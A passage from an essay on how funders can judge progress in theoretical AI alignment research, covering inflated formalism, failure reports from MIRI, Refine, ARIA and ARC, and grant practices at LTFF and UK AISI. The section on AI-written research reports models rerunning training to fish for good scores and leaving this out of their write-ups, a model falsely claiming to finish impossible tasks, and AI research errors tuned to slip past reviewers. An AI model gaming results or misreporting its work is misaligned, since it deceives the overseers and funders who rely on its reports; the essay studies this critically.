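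Finally, someone may claim to understand a concept clearly when nobody else can check. Thornley quotes a passage in which Yudkowsky writes that other people would need to do homework exercises to learn his concept of utility, and that he doesn't know how to prescribe them. He may be right, since experts often know things they can't explain, but a funder can't tell such knowledge from mistaken confidence. To his credit, Yudkowsky then suggested a possible exercise in which students would see choices that supposedly don't fit expected utility and work out how to extract money from whoever made them. Thornley's egg owner, with her rule about rejected options, would be a good test question.

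### Deception and sincere mistakes

People do most of these things without meaning to deceive anyone. Lipton and Steinhardt took several of their examples from their own papers. Steinhardt had included a discussion of "staged strong Doeblin chains" that had little to do with the algorithm he was proposing, and had used an intuitive notion of "coverage" as an explanation without defining it. They later wrote that they had wanted to share half-developed intuitions and had been reluctant to label a core part of the argument as speculation.

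When judging a single paper, it hardly matters whether the researchers exaggerated deliberately or fooled themselves, because an unsupported claim is unsupported in both cases. Asking researchers whether they are exaggerating won't help much, since those who have fooled themselves will sincerely say no.

A researcher's motive matters more for the next grant, and their response to criticism is some evidence of it. Romer and others told Lucas and Moll about the problem with their limit, but they kept the analysis in the paper and a leading journal published it. Romer thought this might show that readers had come to accept mathiness. Wentworth and Lorell, by contrast, publicised the error in their own proof about natural latents, which is a reason to trust their next claim more.

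### When AI writes the research

It is even harder to tell deception from confusion with AI models. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 hours of GPU time each to invent a new training technique. The test compared their techniques with a recent human invention that neither model had seen. Sol's technique achieved 35% of the human technique's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after an adjustment for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance at all.

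Their write-ups gave a better impression. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which gave them more chances to get a good score through random variation. Fable 5's own notes describe some of these runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both models also described their mechanisms at length, though these did little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work they had drawn on. Owen and Bye couldn't tell how far this was intentional cheating, real confusion or incoherent behaviour.

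Because this task was empirical, the researchers could compare scores, look for repeated runs and subtract the gains that came from luck. A misleading essay about the nature of agency has no scores or runs to check, so a reviewer would have fewer ways to notice the problem. Results from two models on one task can't establish how often AI overstates conceptual work.

Bowkis and colleagues argued in May 2026 that AI-written alignment research could be badly misleading even if no model was trying to sabotage it. Their argument starts with what they call fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success. People judge some of these tasks easily, such as whether a picture contains a bus, but make systematic errors on others. Alignment research includes many tasks of the second kind, such as deciding how much an experiment on a deliberately flawed small model reveals about a much more capable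 one.

Developers train models partly on human approval, which teaches a model to avoid the errors that people notice. If an untrained model makes 100 errors and reviewers would catch 80 of them, training that removes exactly those 80 makes the work much better but leaves 20 errors that the reviewers will miss. They will then find nothing wrong with the work, so a clean review is no longer evidence that it is correct.

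Bowkis and colleagues give other reasons why AI errors may be harder to find than human ones. Models make mistakes that people wouldn't, such as naming a test for scheming "scheming_test.py", which lets the model being tested recognize the test. They may produce more work than anyone can review carefully, or arguments that no person can follow. Copies of a model also share their training, so they are likely to make the same errors. Ten papers on the safety of a new AI might each state their uncertainty correctly and still provide little more evidence than one, if all ten depend on the same theory of how AI models behave.

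The argument is partly a forecast. Bowkis and colleagues cite errors in existing models, such as GPT-5.5 falsely reporting in 29% of attempts that it had finished an impossible coding task, but people caught those errors, and uncaught ones are hard to count. They propose ways to measure uncaught errors, such as having one team hide errors in a collection of papers while another tries to find them with AI help. They also compare people's role in heavily automated research to that of a funding body judging what its grants have produced, so funders already have some experience of the problem.

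### Checks a reviewer can run

Here is an invented passage of inflated formalism:

> Let H be the space of interaction histories, A the space of actions, and V: H × A → [0, 1] the human value functional. A policy π is ε-aligned if, for every h in H, the expected value of V(h, a) is at least 1 − ε when a is drawn from π(h).
>
> **Theorem (Compositional Alignment).** Let π₁ and π₂ be ε-aligned, and let π be a policy such that, for every h, π(h) equals π₁(h) or π₂(h). Then π is ε-aligned.
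>
> Alignment is therefore closed under composition, which provides a rigorous foundation for building safe AI from safe components.

The theorem is true, but nobody would have doubted it. It means that if each of two AIs does almost the best possible thing in every situation, so does a system that always copies one of them. The passage contains nothing about how to build either AI or how to find V, which is called "the human value functional" but could be any function with values between 0 and 1.

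Restating the claim without symbols is the quickest check and often the only one needed. Others go further:

- Ask for the smallest non-trivial example. Here that would be two AIs acting at the same time. One opens a gas valve to test a pipe while the other lights a stove. Each action is fine alone, but together they cause an explosion. The theorem covers only systems in which one AI acts at a time, so it leaves out most of what "composition" suggests.
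- Remove an assumption. Suppose each AI only has to score 0.9 on average. One scores 1 in the morning and 0.8 in the afternoon, and the other does the reverse. A system that copies the wrong one each time averages 0.8, so the theorem fails. All the work was being done by the words "for every h".
- Compare it with the closest earlier result. The author should name one and state the difference. In this case it is a first-week exercise: if two functions stay above a line everywhere, so does any function that always equals one of them.
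- Ask what would have counted as failure. With these definitions, the author could never have discovered that alignment isn't preserved. Turner and colleagues' work on power-seeking does better here, because they found a case in which gaining power is usually the wrong choice.

Lipton and Steinhardt suggest that authors ask themselves whether they would rely on the explanation to make a prediction or get a system working. They also accept that high standards can hold back original ideas, which tend to be speculative, and would rather see an idea published with these faults than not at all. A failed check is usually a reason to ask for a smaller claim. If the invented theorem were presented as a remark about switching between two policies, it would be honest, and a funder could see that it was worth little.

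### What a proof checker catches and misses

Software that verifies proofs would catch some of the errors described in this section. In one of Lucas's papers, a proof required a fraction to be less than 1, but a formula on the same page implied that it was greater than 1. Romer considered this an ordinary oversight but was troubled that no colleague, referee or editor had noticed. A proof checker would have rejected that step, as well as the faulty proof in the Adam paper. Such checking matters more now that AI can produce proofs faster than people can read them.

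But a checker would have accepted a correct proof of the same theorem about Adam, even though the theorem covered the wrong kind of problem. It would also accept the invented theorem about composition, because the software treats "human value functional" only as a label. It can even accept a theorem whose assumptions contradict each other, since anything follows from a contradiction. A reviewer can guard against that by asking for an example of a system that satisfies all the assumptions, which the software can verify.

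The theorems on Thornley's list would pass as well, because the mistake was in the English sentences about them.

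## Should a report that an agenda has failed count as output?

Researchers who report that their own agenda failed aren't inflating their progress, so a funder has some reason to trust them. How much the funder learns depends on why the work stopped:

- Impossibility result. Someone proves that no method of a certain kind can work. One example in MIRI's review of 2018 is Stuart Armstrong's "Occam's Razor is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents". To illustrate the problem, a person who loses at chess may want to win and play badly, or want to lose and play well. Anyone can check a proof of this kind, and it warns every team at once, but only about methods that fit its assumptions.
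- Reasoned decision to stop. People tried something and explain why they no longer expect it to work. Others can learn which steps failed, but they have to judge how good the attempt was.
- Change of view about timing or usefulness. The researchers may still think the idea is sound, but expect it to arrive too late or matter less. A funder with a different forecast can reasonably carry on.
- Quiet abandonment. The updates just stop. Nobody outside can tell whether the idea failed, the money ran out or the researchers got bored, and another team may repeat the work.

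### MIRI's 2017 programme

In 2017 MIRI began a research programme alongside its older Agent Foundations work. It wanted to find a way to build AI systems that people could understand and align, as an alternative to gradient descent, the trial-and-error adjustment that trains neural networks. MIRI's researchers built software to test their intuitions. In 2018 Nate Soares wrote that none of them expected the research to die out soon, and that some hoped it might eventually let them tackle every basic alignment problem.

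MIRI kept most of this work secret, so outsiders had to rely on its own descriptions. In its review of 2018, MIRI called progress on the new programme "steady and significant", though slower than it would have liked. MIRI also scored its published research, mostly on Agent Foundations, against predictions Scott Garrabrant had made a year earlier. The research met his predictions in two of five areas and fell short in the other three. MIRI warned that these scores were a poor guide to its overall progress, because it had kept more research private than Garrabrant expected. It made no predictions for 2019.

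In December 2020, MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* reported that the programme had "largely failed". Soares meant that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. He didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong, though he still had some hope for the theory. They stopped partly because the work was going too slowly, given how soon they thought human-level AI might arrive. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the research and others moved to different projects.

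Funders learned from this report that MIRI's leaders had lost confidence in their main programme after describing its progress as steady in both 2018 and 2019, so a funder should give less weight to the next encouraging report about secret work. Researchers outside MIRI learned very little, because MIRI didn't describe the systems it had built or the step that had gone too slowly. Someone looking for an alternative to gradient descent in 2021 couldn't tell whether they were repeating MIRI's mistakes.

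By the time of the update, MIRI had received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy and $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund that year. It held no formal fundraiser that winter because it wanted to wait until its plans were more solid. Most of the money therefore came before the admission and can't have been a reward for it.

### MIRI's move to policy

After the 2020 update, MIRI continued to support both lines of research, including Agent Foundations, on a smaller scale in 2021 and 2022 while it looked for better plans. In 2023 it changed its strategy, and *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* explains that policy and communications would probably take priority over research from then on. MIRI's leaders had become less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of them had expected. They had also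 become more hopeful about governments, because the public and policymakers had taken warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI's leaders had expected. MIRI now wanted an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. One person at MIRI disagreed in a note to the update, arguing that research was still MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term.

The Agent Foundations team left MIRI at the end of June 2024. MIRI (2024) explained that Soares and Yudkowsky had grown more pessimistic about such work "yielding significant results within the relevant timeframes". In the comments on *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024), someone from MIRI added that its leaders didn't have enough hope in the research to keep funding it. The commenter still thought the research did more good than harm.

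MIRI's decision was a judgement about timing, and MIRI did not report that anyone had refuted the theory. A funder has little reason to copy the decision if they expect powerful AI to take decades, or if they expect MIRI's campaign for a halt to succeed, because a halt would give slow research time to finish. One commenter asked why MIRI wouldn't want to host research that a pause would make time for.

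The researchers had trouble finding money afterwards. A little over a month after losing his job, Abram Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that he had not yet secured any, and invited readers to support him directly. He planned to continue much the same research. A new group set up for several former MIRI researchers applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund but got only a relatively small amount. MIRI had reserves of $16 million, enough for just over two years. According to *MIRI's 2024 End-of-Year Update*, MIRI didn't know how many of the funders who had supported its alignment research in 2019 would also support its policy work.

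Demski also disagreed with MIRI about secrecy. In 2018 Soares had expected secrecy to speed up research considerably by letting people think more freely. Demski thought it slowed research down by removing feedback. If he was right, secrecy may be one reason the 2017 programme went so slowly, though outsiders can't check because the work was kept secret.

### Refine

Adam Shimi's report on Refine is much easier to learn from. Refine was an incubator that ran from August to October 2022 at Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, with funding from LTFF. Shimi wanted it to produce conceptual alignment researchers with agendas radically different from existing ones. In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022), he counted zero successes among the five participants. Two were pursuing their own ideas, but these weren't radically different. One was still developing an agenda, one had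 found an opportunity to help the field grow, and one needed to learn more first.

Shimi could easily have presented the programme as a success, since its participants published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum and all said they would highly recommend it. He listed these benefits separately from the original target.

He also explained what he thought had gone wrong. He had advertised mostly on effective altruist and rationalist sites, which would not attract linguists or sociologists. Each participant had room to improve on at least one trait he considered essential, such as generating their own ideas or coping with the difficulties of independent research. He had taught mostly by discussing his own ideas and giving feedback, and he wished he had started with a survey of the field and exercises in finding flaws in people's models of alignment.

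These details could help someone design a better incubator, but they are weaker evidence about whether incubators can work at all, since Shimi ran only one group and judged it a few weeks after it finished. He had also come to doubt the incubator's goal, because training people to find new directions leaves the hardest questions to them. He cancelled plans for further groups and went back to research at Conjecture. He therefore kept his job, but he didn't report any new grant.

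### Safeguarded AI

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research for the UK government, changed the direction of its own £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI. The original plan was to develop mathematical tools for proving that systems are safe, train specialised AI to use them, and demonstrate the results in areas such as power grids.

In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the main competition for the specialised AI shortly before applications closed. David Dalrymple, who ran the programme, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected and would probably acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. He already thought it more likely than not that he would select no team, and when he mentioned this, a colleague suggested stopping straight away.

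ARIA later also dropped a planned call for demonstrations in physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that rapid AI progress had disproved an assumption behind those demonstrations, that dangerous AI might not become openly available. Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple, described another change in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026. She explained that the original plan was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should be used only through mathematically checked "gatekeepers", but timely international agreement on this had become less likely.

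ARIA changed its view about timing and usefulness, and it stated its assumptions clearly enough for others to test them. Its forecast about proof-writing looks good so far, given the computer-checkable proofs that OpenAI released in October 2026. But ARIA cancelled the competition before the winning team could begin, so the decision is not evidence that specialised AI would have failed.

The people already in the programme did well. ARIA moved £18 million from the specialised AI to the mathematical tools, let existing projects finish and considered extending a few of them. Dalrymple stayed on as technical adviser. Teams that had been preparing bids presumably wasted some work. ARIA could also admit that its assumptions had changed more easily than a grantee could, because ARIA controlled the budget.

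### A former insider's doubts about ARC

People who leave an agenda can report that it is failing while others continue working on it. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025) explains why someone who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 became very sceptical of its plans. He wrote it with ARC's support. While he worked there, he had offered to explain the agenda publicly, but he kept putting it off because he never felt he fully understood Christiano's thinking.

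He worried most about facts that have no explanation inside a network. GPT-2, an early language model, continues "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did, and ARC's method has to accept this as a brute fact. But if the method also accepts "the model behaves nicely when asked to" as a brute fact, it will miss a model that behaves nicely only to deceive people. He didn't see how ARC could separate the two cases. He also disclosed that ARC had put its attempt to create a formal language for heuristic arguments on the "back-burner". Outsiders often can't tell that a project has been set aside unless someone like him reports it.

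Because he described specific obstacles, ARC's researchers could answer them. After further discussion, one researcher accepted that no realistic use of the method could avoid the question of brute facts, and thought the question worth working on sooner. In 2026 Christiano replied that ARC now expected to explain everything that happens in a purely computational system, such as how much less often a chess model wins after losing its queen. Brute facts would come only from real-world data, and ARC would look for the simplest ones that accounted for the model's behaviour. Christiano thought the new answers were bolder and easier to prove wrong.

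The former employee said he was no longer close enough to the work to respond. The Alignment Research Center has also pointed out that much of what it now considers central isn't in his critique. A funder who reads a failure report should therefore check its date and ask whether anyone has answered it.

### Should funders reward failure reports?

The most direct argument for rewarding reports of failed agendas is that they save other people time. Spending a month writing up a three-year project adds about 3% to its length, and is worth it if it saves other teams more than a month of wasted work. But writing a report takes up the researchers' own time and mostly benefits other people, so researchers will write too few unless someone pays them to.

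Reporting failures also makes a researcher's later claims more credible. Suppose a funder thinks a project has a 20% chance of having succeeded. If the researcher would claim success whatever happened, the funder learns nothing from the claim. If she claims success for all her successes but only a quarter of her failures, her claim has a likelihood ratio of 4 and raises the probability to 50%. Because Shimi reported a zero out of five, funders have good reason to believe him if he later reports a five.

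The main reason for caution is that a failed attempt may reflect the team more than the idea. Suppose an idea has a 30% chance of being workable. If the team had only a 25% chance of making a workable idea succeed, its failure lowers the probability that the idea is workable from 30% to about 24%. If the team had an 80% chance, failure lowers it to about 8%. Soares couldn't rule out that MIRI had carried out its own programme badly, so other researchers shouldn't treat the 2020 update as strong evidence against the idea behind the programme.

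Rewards could also encourage researchers to choose projects that were bound to fail, or to call an obstacle fundamental when they were just tired of the project. A funder can limit this by paying only for reports on projects that specialists had considered promising beforehand, and by asking one of those specialists to check the obstacle. To reduce what researchers lose by admitting failure, without making failure profitable, the funder could sensibly offer a month or two of extra salary for a good report and decide separately whether to fund the researcher's next project.

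### What a useful report contains

An informative failure report should include:

- the original aim, in the words the researchers used at the start
- the point where the work broke, described precisely enough for someone else to check
- what they tried, for how long, and with what skills
- what new result or change in the world would make the question worth reopening.

The cases here vary a lot by this standard:

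| Case | Where it broke | What people tried | What would reopen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's 2017 programme | Too slow, for unknown reasons | Mostly secret | Finding and correcting unspecified mistakes |
| MIRI's Agent Foundations team | Unlikely to deliver in time | Partly published | More time, by implication |
| Refine | Recruitment, selection and teaching | Described in detail | A better-designed programme, if the aim is still worthwhile |
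| ARIA's specialised AI | General models improved too fast | Cancelled before the main phase | General models lacking the skills, by implication |
| Critique of ARC | Specific gaps in the theory | Described in part | Answers to those gaps, some of which ARC has since offered |

The easiest part of such a report to leave out is what would make the approach worth trying again. For example, a report might explain that a proof fails because it needs two sources of error to be independent, and that the approach would be worth trying again if there were a way to bound their correlation. A reader who later finds such a bound will know where to use it.

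Funders can also ask researchers to describe failure before they start. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano gave ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He also thought that if ARC was going to fail, it had a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months. ARC's funders can ask in 2027 which of its bets have failed.

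## How do funders read progress reports?

ARC's funders will have to judge its bets partly from what ARC tells them, and few funders have explained how they read such accounts. The best record for independent theorists comes from LTFF, whose managers published their reasons for many grants but wrote much less about the results of those grants.

### Adam Shimi's $60,000

In 2021, the year before he ran Refine, Adam Shimi got $60,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund for a year of independent alignment research. He had finished a PhD on the theory of distributed computing in 2020 and wanted to change fields. Adam Gleave, the fund manager who evaluated the application, explained his reasons for funding it in the fund's grant report, *May 2021* (2021).

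Gleave relied mostly on Shimi's writing about AI. He particularly liked a literature review on goal-directedness, which he thought was an excellent introduction. Shimi planned to formalise the concept next. Gleave doubted that anyone would find a formalism that everybody accepted, but he thought attempts would reveal hidden assumptions. The grant could therefore be useful even if Shimi never reached his stated goal, which makes it hard to say what a bad progress report would have looked like.

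Gleave usually set a high bar for long periods of independent research, because he thought it was hard to be productive alone. Shimi's PhD suggested that he could manage without much oversight. Evan Hubinger of MIRI was also talking to Shimi for about an hour a week, and Gleave expected this to provide some accountability. (Hubinger was a guest manager at LTFF that round and took no part in the vote.) Shimi was looking for a permanent job, and the grant would support him until he found one.

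The main evidence against Shimi was that his work in distributed computing had only six citations. One paper had appeared at a leading conference, but Gleave didn't know the field well enough to judge the papers. Relying on such evidence was reasonable when choosing someone just starting in alignment. LTFF doesn't seem to have published an account of what he did with the year.

### Renewals

When a researcher applies for a renewal, the manager can look at what the last grant produced, but sometimes little of it is written down. LTFF had funded Joe Collman in 2019 and 2020 when he applied again in 2021. He had found a new problem with debate between AI systems and was developing a version that splits one debater into separate agents and keeps one of them behind a "veil of ignorance". Gleave interviewed him and thought the idea was promising, but couldn't assess it fully because there was no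 detailed write-up.

According to *July 2021* by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, Gleave would normally want to see a record of successful projects after several years of funding. He still gave Collman the benefit of the doubt because ambitious research may not produce results quickly, and the fund paid another $35,000. He wrote that he would give concrete output more weight next time.

Telling Collman this in advance was useful, but outsiders can't see whether it made a difference. His name isn't on the fund's public list of grants from January 2022 to April 2023. He may not have applied, or may have asked for privacy.

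The grants to Alexander Turner are more informative because the manager, Oliver Habryka, started out sceptical. LTFF first gave Turner $30,000 in 2019, for work that included impact measures, which are ways of limiting how much an AI changes the world. Habryka thought this work was very unlikely to help much with the core problems of alignment, but he liked that Turner had reviewed mathematics textbooks in public, asked for criticism early and written up his ideas clearly. Even so, he wouldn't have recommended such a large grant if researchers he trusted hadn't been excited about the work.

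By 2020 Habryka thought Turner's approach was more workable than he had expected, and several people had told him that the research had changed their thinking. In 2021 he recommended a third grant without investigating much further. Bergal and colleagues list another $220,000 for Turner in April 2023. Habryka still disagreed with Turner's choice of direction, but considered the grants to him probably among the fund's best in recent years. Turner had found more insight than Habryka expected in an approach Habryka had often thought would be fruitless.

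A result that changes a sceptic's mind is good evidence of progress, because research that was getting nowhere would rarely do that. But Habryka wrote that he didn't have the space or time to explain how the results had changed his views, so another funder can't check his reasoning. He had also recommended earlier grants to Turner, which gave him some reason to think well of those grants.

Hubinger was the most open about relying on a person's record. In 2021 he recommended $35,000 for John Wentworth to develop tools for testing the natural abstraction hypothesis. He found the project exciting but would have supported it even if he hadn't, because he thought people who had done good work should have "a sort of tenure" that let them pursue ideas other people didn't find exciting. Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, who were at MIRI with Hubinger, also thought highly of Wentworth's work. Four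 of LTFF's six managers gave the application the highest possible score.

A researcher with this kind of tenure doesn't need an impressive report every year, which suits someone whose best ideas take a long time. But the three named supporters all worked at the same institute, so they may have shared blind spots. The published reasoning also got shorter as Wentworth's grants got larger. LTFF gave him $180,000 in September 2022 and $200,000 in January 2024, and published only a brief description of each project.

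Zhang, Parikh and colleagues explain in the fund's report on May 2023 to March 2024 that the fund leaned towards approving a grant if one manager was very excited and the others were neutral. They thought strong individual enthusiasm was better than mild agreement at finding rare, large successes. A grantee's progress report therefore mainly had to convince one manager, as long as nobody else strongly objected.

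### What LTFF recorded afterwards

Zhang and colleagues describe seven grants at length, and two of the descriptions include a paragraph headed "Outcomes". Gabriel Mukobi received $40,680 towards a master's degree at Stanford and reported that the money let him study and do research instead of taking part-time jobs. He produced several publications, got into four of the six PhD programmes he applied to, and didn't need the whole grant because he finished a term early. Joshua Clymer received $1,500 for computing. He published a paper and a benchmark, and found that models trained to follow instructions on easy tasks don't naturally do so on hard ones.

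Neither project was conceptual, and LTFF added no such paragraph for any theorist. A degree, a PhD offer or a published benchmark is easy to record.

Even a published experiment can be hard to value. Logan Smith got $40,000 for work on sparse autoencoders, a technique for finding recognisable features inside a model. Linchuan Zhang, the report's main author, thought sparse autoencoder work by independent researchers and Anthropic was among the most meaningful progress in AI safety in 2023. A senior researcher who saw a draft strongly disagreed about the independent work, saying only Anthropic's gave others enough evidence to build on. Zhang didn't have the expertise to settle the question, and a manager comparing two new definitions of agency would have even less evidence to judge by.

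Sometimes a funder publishes a grant's outcome only because someone needs more money. In early 2021 LTFF gave David Reber $3,273 to work with the researcher Michael Cohen on a cautious type of AI agent. Hubinger expected the project to lead Reber to more theoretical work. In its next report, the fund mentioned that Reber had stopped working with Cohen, but only to explain why it was now paying James Bernardi $28,320 to take over the project.

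The fund investigated some renewals more thoroughly. Before recommending $85,000 for the AI Safety Camp, where newcomers try out research, Habryka surveyed some former participants and talked to others who had since done promising work. He concluded that the camp still had too little mentoring but that some people had benefited a lot. A manager can evaluate a theorist in a similar way by asking readers what they did differently because of the theorist's work.

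### How much is public

From January 2022 to April 2023, LTFF paid out $12.16 million in 327 grants, an average of about $37,000. Fifty-two grantees, who received $1.41 million in total, asked the fund not to publish a report on their grants. Bergal and colleagues wrote longer accounts of only 15 grants and described most of the others in one line each. In May 2021, the managers had explained almost every grant. Applications then rose from about 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in early 2023, leaving the managers less time for each.

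These reports cover only the grants LTFF made, so readers can't learn from them what kind of progress report led to a refusal, or how often one changed a manager's mind. The fund also didn't publish the progress reports themselves, and its managers' private conversations with researchers are mostly unavailable to outsiders.

At LTFF, Habryka usually suggested stipends about 30% below an industry salary, partly to avoid attracting people who expected little supervision and thought they could get away without much visible progress. The lower pay may have discouraged some of them, but it doesn't help a manager tell whether a sincere researcher is stuck.

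### The Alignment Project's milestones

AISI's Alignment Project used a much more formal process. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* asked applicants to begin with up to 500 words on the problem, up to 500 on deliverables and timeline, and up to 200 on the budget. They could also list five earlier pieces of work. AISI judged the proposals on five criteria:

- Relevance. Does the project address a well-defined problem within the programme's aims?
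- Feasibility. Are the objectives, method and expected outcomes clear, and can the team achieve them in the time available?
- Innovation. Does it go beyond a small improvement on existing work?
- Actionability. Will it produce tangible outputs that somebody can use?
- Capability. Does the team have the skills and resources to deliver?

A proposal had to pass all five. AISI received more than 800 applications, and its timetable allowed reviewers about a week between the deadline and the first decisions.

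Each shortlisted applicant then had three or four weeks to improve the proposal with an AISI researcher, called a research sponsor. The sponsor had no seat on the final panel. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), this was to avoid bias from a sponsor who had become an advocate for the proposal. At LTFF, by contrast, an enthusiastic manager could decide the outcome.

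UK AISI shortlisted 101 projects in its first round and funded 60, fewer than 8% of the applications. LTFF accepted 37% of the applications it received between January 2022 and April 2023. AISI says it awarded over £27 million in total, or roughly £450,000 a project, so it made sense to check each one more carefully. When AISI announced the awards, it said applications for the next round would open in summer 2026, but the programme is still closed. AISI expects to offer other academic grants.

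Researchers normally get their money monthly in arrears, after submitting reports against milestones, though AISI may make one payment in advance in exceptional cases. Most projects also have a monthly call with the research sponsor, and the reporting rules depend on a project's size and length. At the end, the researchers submit a final report and AISI checks whether they have met all the agreed outcomes. If they can't finish, they must tell AISI, which holds a formal review. The funders may then end the grant or ask for some of the money back unless there are "valid reasons" for stopping. UK AISI's *Grants* describes the same payment rule for its Challenge Fund, which offers up to £200,000 per project for research on AI safety and security.

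### What can a mathematician promise?

AISI told applicants that it had no preference between theory and experiment and would accept a research paper as a deliverable. But a mathematician who promises a theorem may discover in the second month that the question was badly posed.

A milestone can fail to capture progress, as ARC's no-coincidence conjecture shows. If ARC's milestone had been to prove the early version about triangles in graphs, ARC would have met it and learned almost nothing about neural networks. ARC made progress by replacing that question, which would not have counted towards the milestone.

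Paying in arrears also encourages researchers to promise things they are confident they can deliver. Suppose a researcher promises a draft paper within six months, and has a 95% chance of producing one if the research is going well and an 85% chance if it isn't. A funder who initially thought there was a 20% chance that she was making progress would raise that estimate only to about 22% on receiving the draft. Suppose instead that she promises to prove or refute a particular lemma, and has an 80% chance of doing so if the research is going well and a 30% chance if it isn't. Success would raise the funder's estimate to 40%. But even if the research were going well, she would have a 20% chance of missing the milestone and perhaps losing a payment, so she has a good reason to promise the draft.

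The funder can reduce this problem by agreeing beforehand that several results would meet the milestone. For example, the researcher might deliver a proof, a counterexample, or an explanation of why the question doesn't capture what it was meant to by month six. The explanation would include an example and a better question, and a specialist would check it, since a researcher who was merely stuck might also blame the question. The funder should pay her salary for any of the three, and decide separately whether the result justifies another grant.

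AISI's rules seem flexible enough for this, because the sponsor and the applicant can work out the details together, and a paper showing that a question is badly posed would still count as a paper. It is unknown whether AISI has agreed to such milestones, since no funded theory project seems to have published its milestones. For example, AISI's announcement describes a project in which the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, with colleagues, will study how to design rules and incentives for AI systems, including what an AI should remember or deliberately forget. It explains what the team hopes to learn, but not what it has to deliver or when. AISI also hasn't published any final reviews, or said how often researchers have missed milestones or what it accepts as a valid reason for missing them. Many projects are probably still running, since the recommended length was 6 to 24 months.

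Other grants handle the uncertainty by making part of the money depend on a progress report. In 2021 a committee that included LTFF's parent organisation awarded Josh Jacobson $53,000 for research on practical ways to protect people's safety and productivity, with another $53,000 to follow if his six-month progress report was satisfactory. The committee split the grant because the request was fairly large and nobody knew whether the project would work. A theorist could be paid in the same way, and would have six months to look for the right question before anyone judged their results.

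A funder can also pay for research after it is done. In October 2023 LTFF paid Thomas Kwa and Drake Thomas $14,880 each for completed research on what can go wrong when someone optimises an imperfect measure and extreme values are unusually common. With a retroactive grant like this, the manager can read the result instead of a forecast of it, but the researchers need other income in the meantime.

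Resolution says it will use its $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving to make progress towards higher-confidence alignment, or to find evidence and obstacles that show why alignment is hard. If it finds a convincing obstacle, it will therefore have done part of what it promised.

### Updates that anyone can read

Some independent researchers report to the public. For several years, Wentworth has published a plan for AI alignment near the end of the year. In *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023), he hopes to understand agency and abstraction well enough to interpret AI systems reliably. He would then look through an AI's internal concepts for a good goal and direct the AI's own planning toward it. He says he isn't committed to this exact route. He compares many possible plans and works on the obstacles they share.

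Wentworth wrote in *The Plan − 2025 Update* that the plan hadn't changed much in recent years. This is weak evidence of whether he is making progress, because a good long-term plan and a stalled one could both stay the same. The plan also has no deadlines that could show whether he is behind. He doesn't report a simple number because he expected the available measures of alignment to mislead researchers. In his original post, *The Plan*, he argued that they would do so in the same way that repeatedly improving gliders' range would mislead someone trying to reach the moon.

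A series of posts lets readers notice changes that a single report could hide. In the comments on Wentworth's *The Plan 2022 Update* (2022), for example, one reader pointed out that the plan had previously involved human values, because Wentworth considered them harder than corrigibility. A funder can ask whether a result or only a new preference caused the change. The funder could also compare the posts with Wentworth's grant applications. Under his 2024 grant, he was meant to use products to get feedback on the theory, so a later update should explain whether he built any and what he learned.

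In *My AGI safety research* (2025), Steven Byrnes, another independent researcher, reviews his past year and sets out a plan for the next. It covers eight lines of work, including the neuroscience of human social instincts and how an AI trained by reward might avoid becoming ruthless. Readers can compare the plan for 2026 with his account of what he did, which is harder when a grantee reports only to a funder.

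Publishing also makes it easier to get a grant. When LTFF funded David Manheim in 2019, Habryka wasn't excited about the project but trusted his judgement, partly because Manheim discussed his thinking openly online. Habryka wrote that he would be fairly hesitant to recommend another such grant if Manheim stopped doing this. When Daniel Eth, another LTFF manager, recommended Tegan McCaslin's third grant, he advised her to share more unfinished work. He thought this would bring her more feedback and help people find her research, which he felt deserved more attention.

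### Reading a report line by line

Suppose a researcher has a year's grant to define when an AI's summary of a document is faithful. Her overseer reads the summary and decides whether to approve a plan. Here is her invented six-month report, with a careful grantmaker's notes:

| Report | Grantmaker's notes |
|---|---|
| These six months have been very productive, and I feel much less confused about summaries. | No evidence. She might write this whatever had happened. |
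| I published four posts, which got 310 karma in total. | She has been working and people liked it. Do the posts contain more than one idea? |
| In my application, I called a summary faithful if it leads to the same decision as the full document. | Clear enough to attack, but not new. |
| This fails if the AI leaves out a serious risk together with the safeguard that removes it. | Good evidence. She broke her own definition, and anyone can check the example. |
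| I now also require the same decision after the overseer learns that any one fact in the document is wrong. | This catches the example. If the safeguard turns out not to work, someone who read only the summary still doesn't know about the risk. |
| But if a plan must pass at least 10 of 20 tests, a faithful summary can need 18 bits, when the full results take only 20. | Good evidence. She looked for a cost of her own repair and found a serious one. |
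| A proof checker has verified this. | It's correct. That says nothing about whether the definition is right. |
| A complexity theorist I had never met read a draft and pointed out a similar known argument. | Useful, and honest about novelty. Ask to see the comments. |
| I have postponed the tests on language models that I proposed. | She has changed the plan and admits it. Ask why. |
| This work lays the foundation for overseeing superintelligence. | No evidence. Nothing above supports it. |
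| By the end of the grant I will find a weaker requirement that allows short summaries in the 20-test case and still catches the hidden risk, or prove that none exists. If I can do neither, I will stop. | A promise she could fail to keep. Compare it with the next report. |

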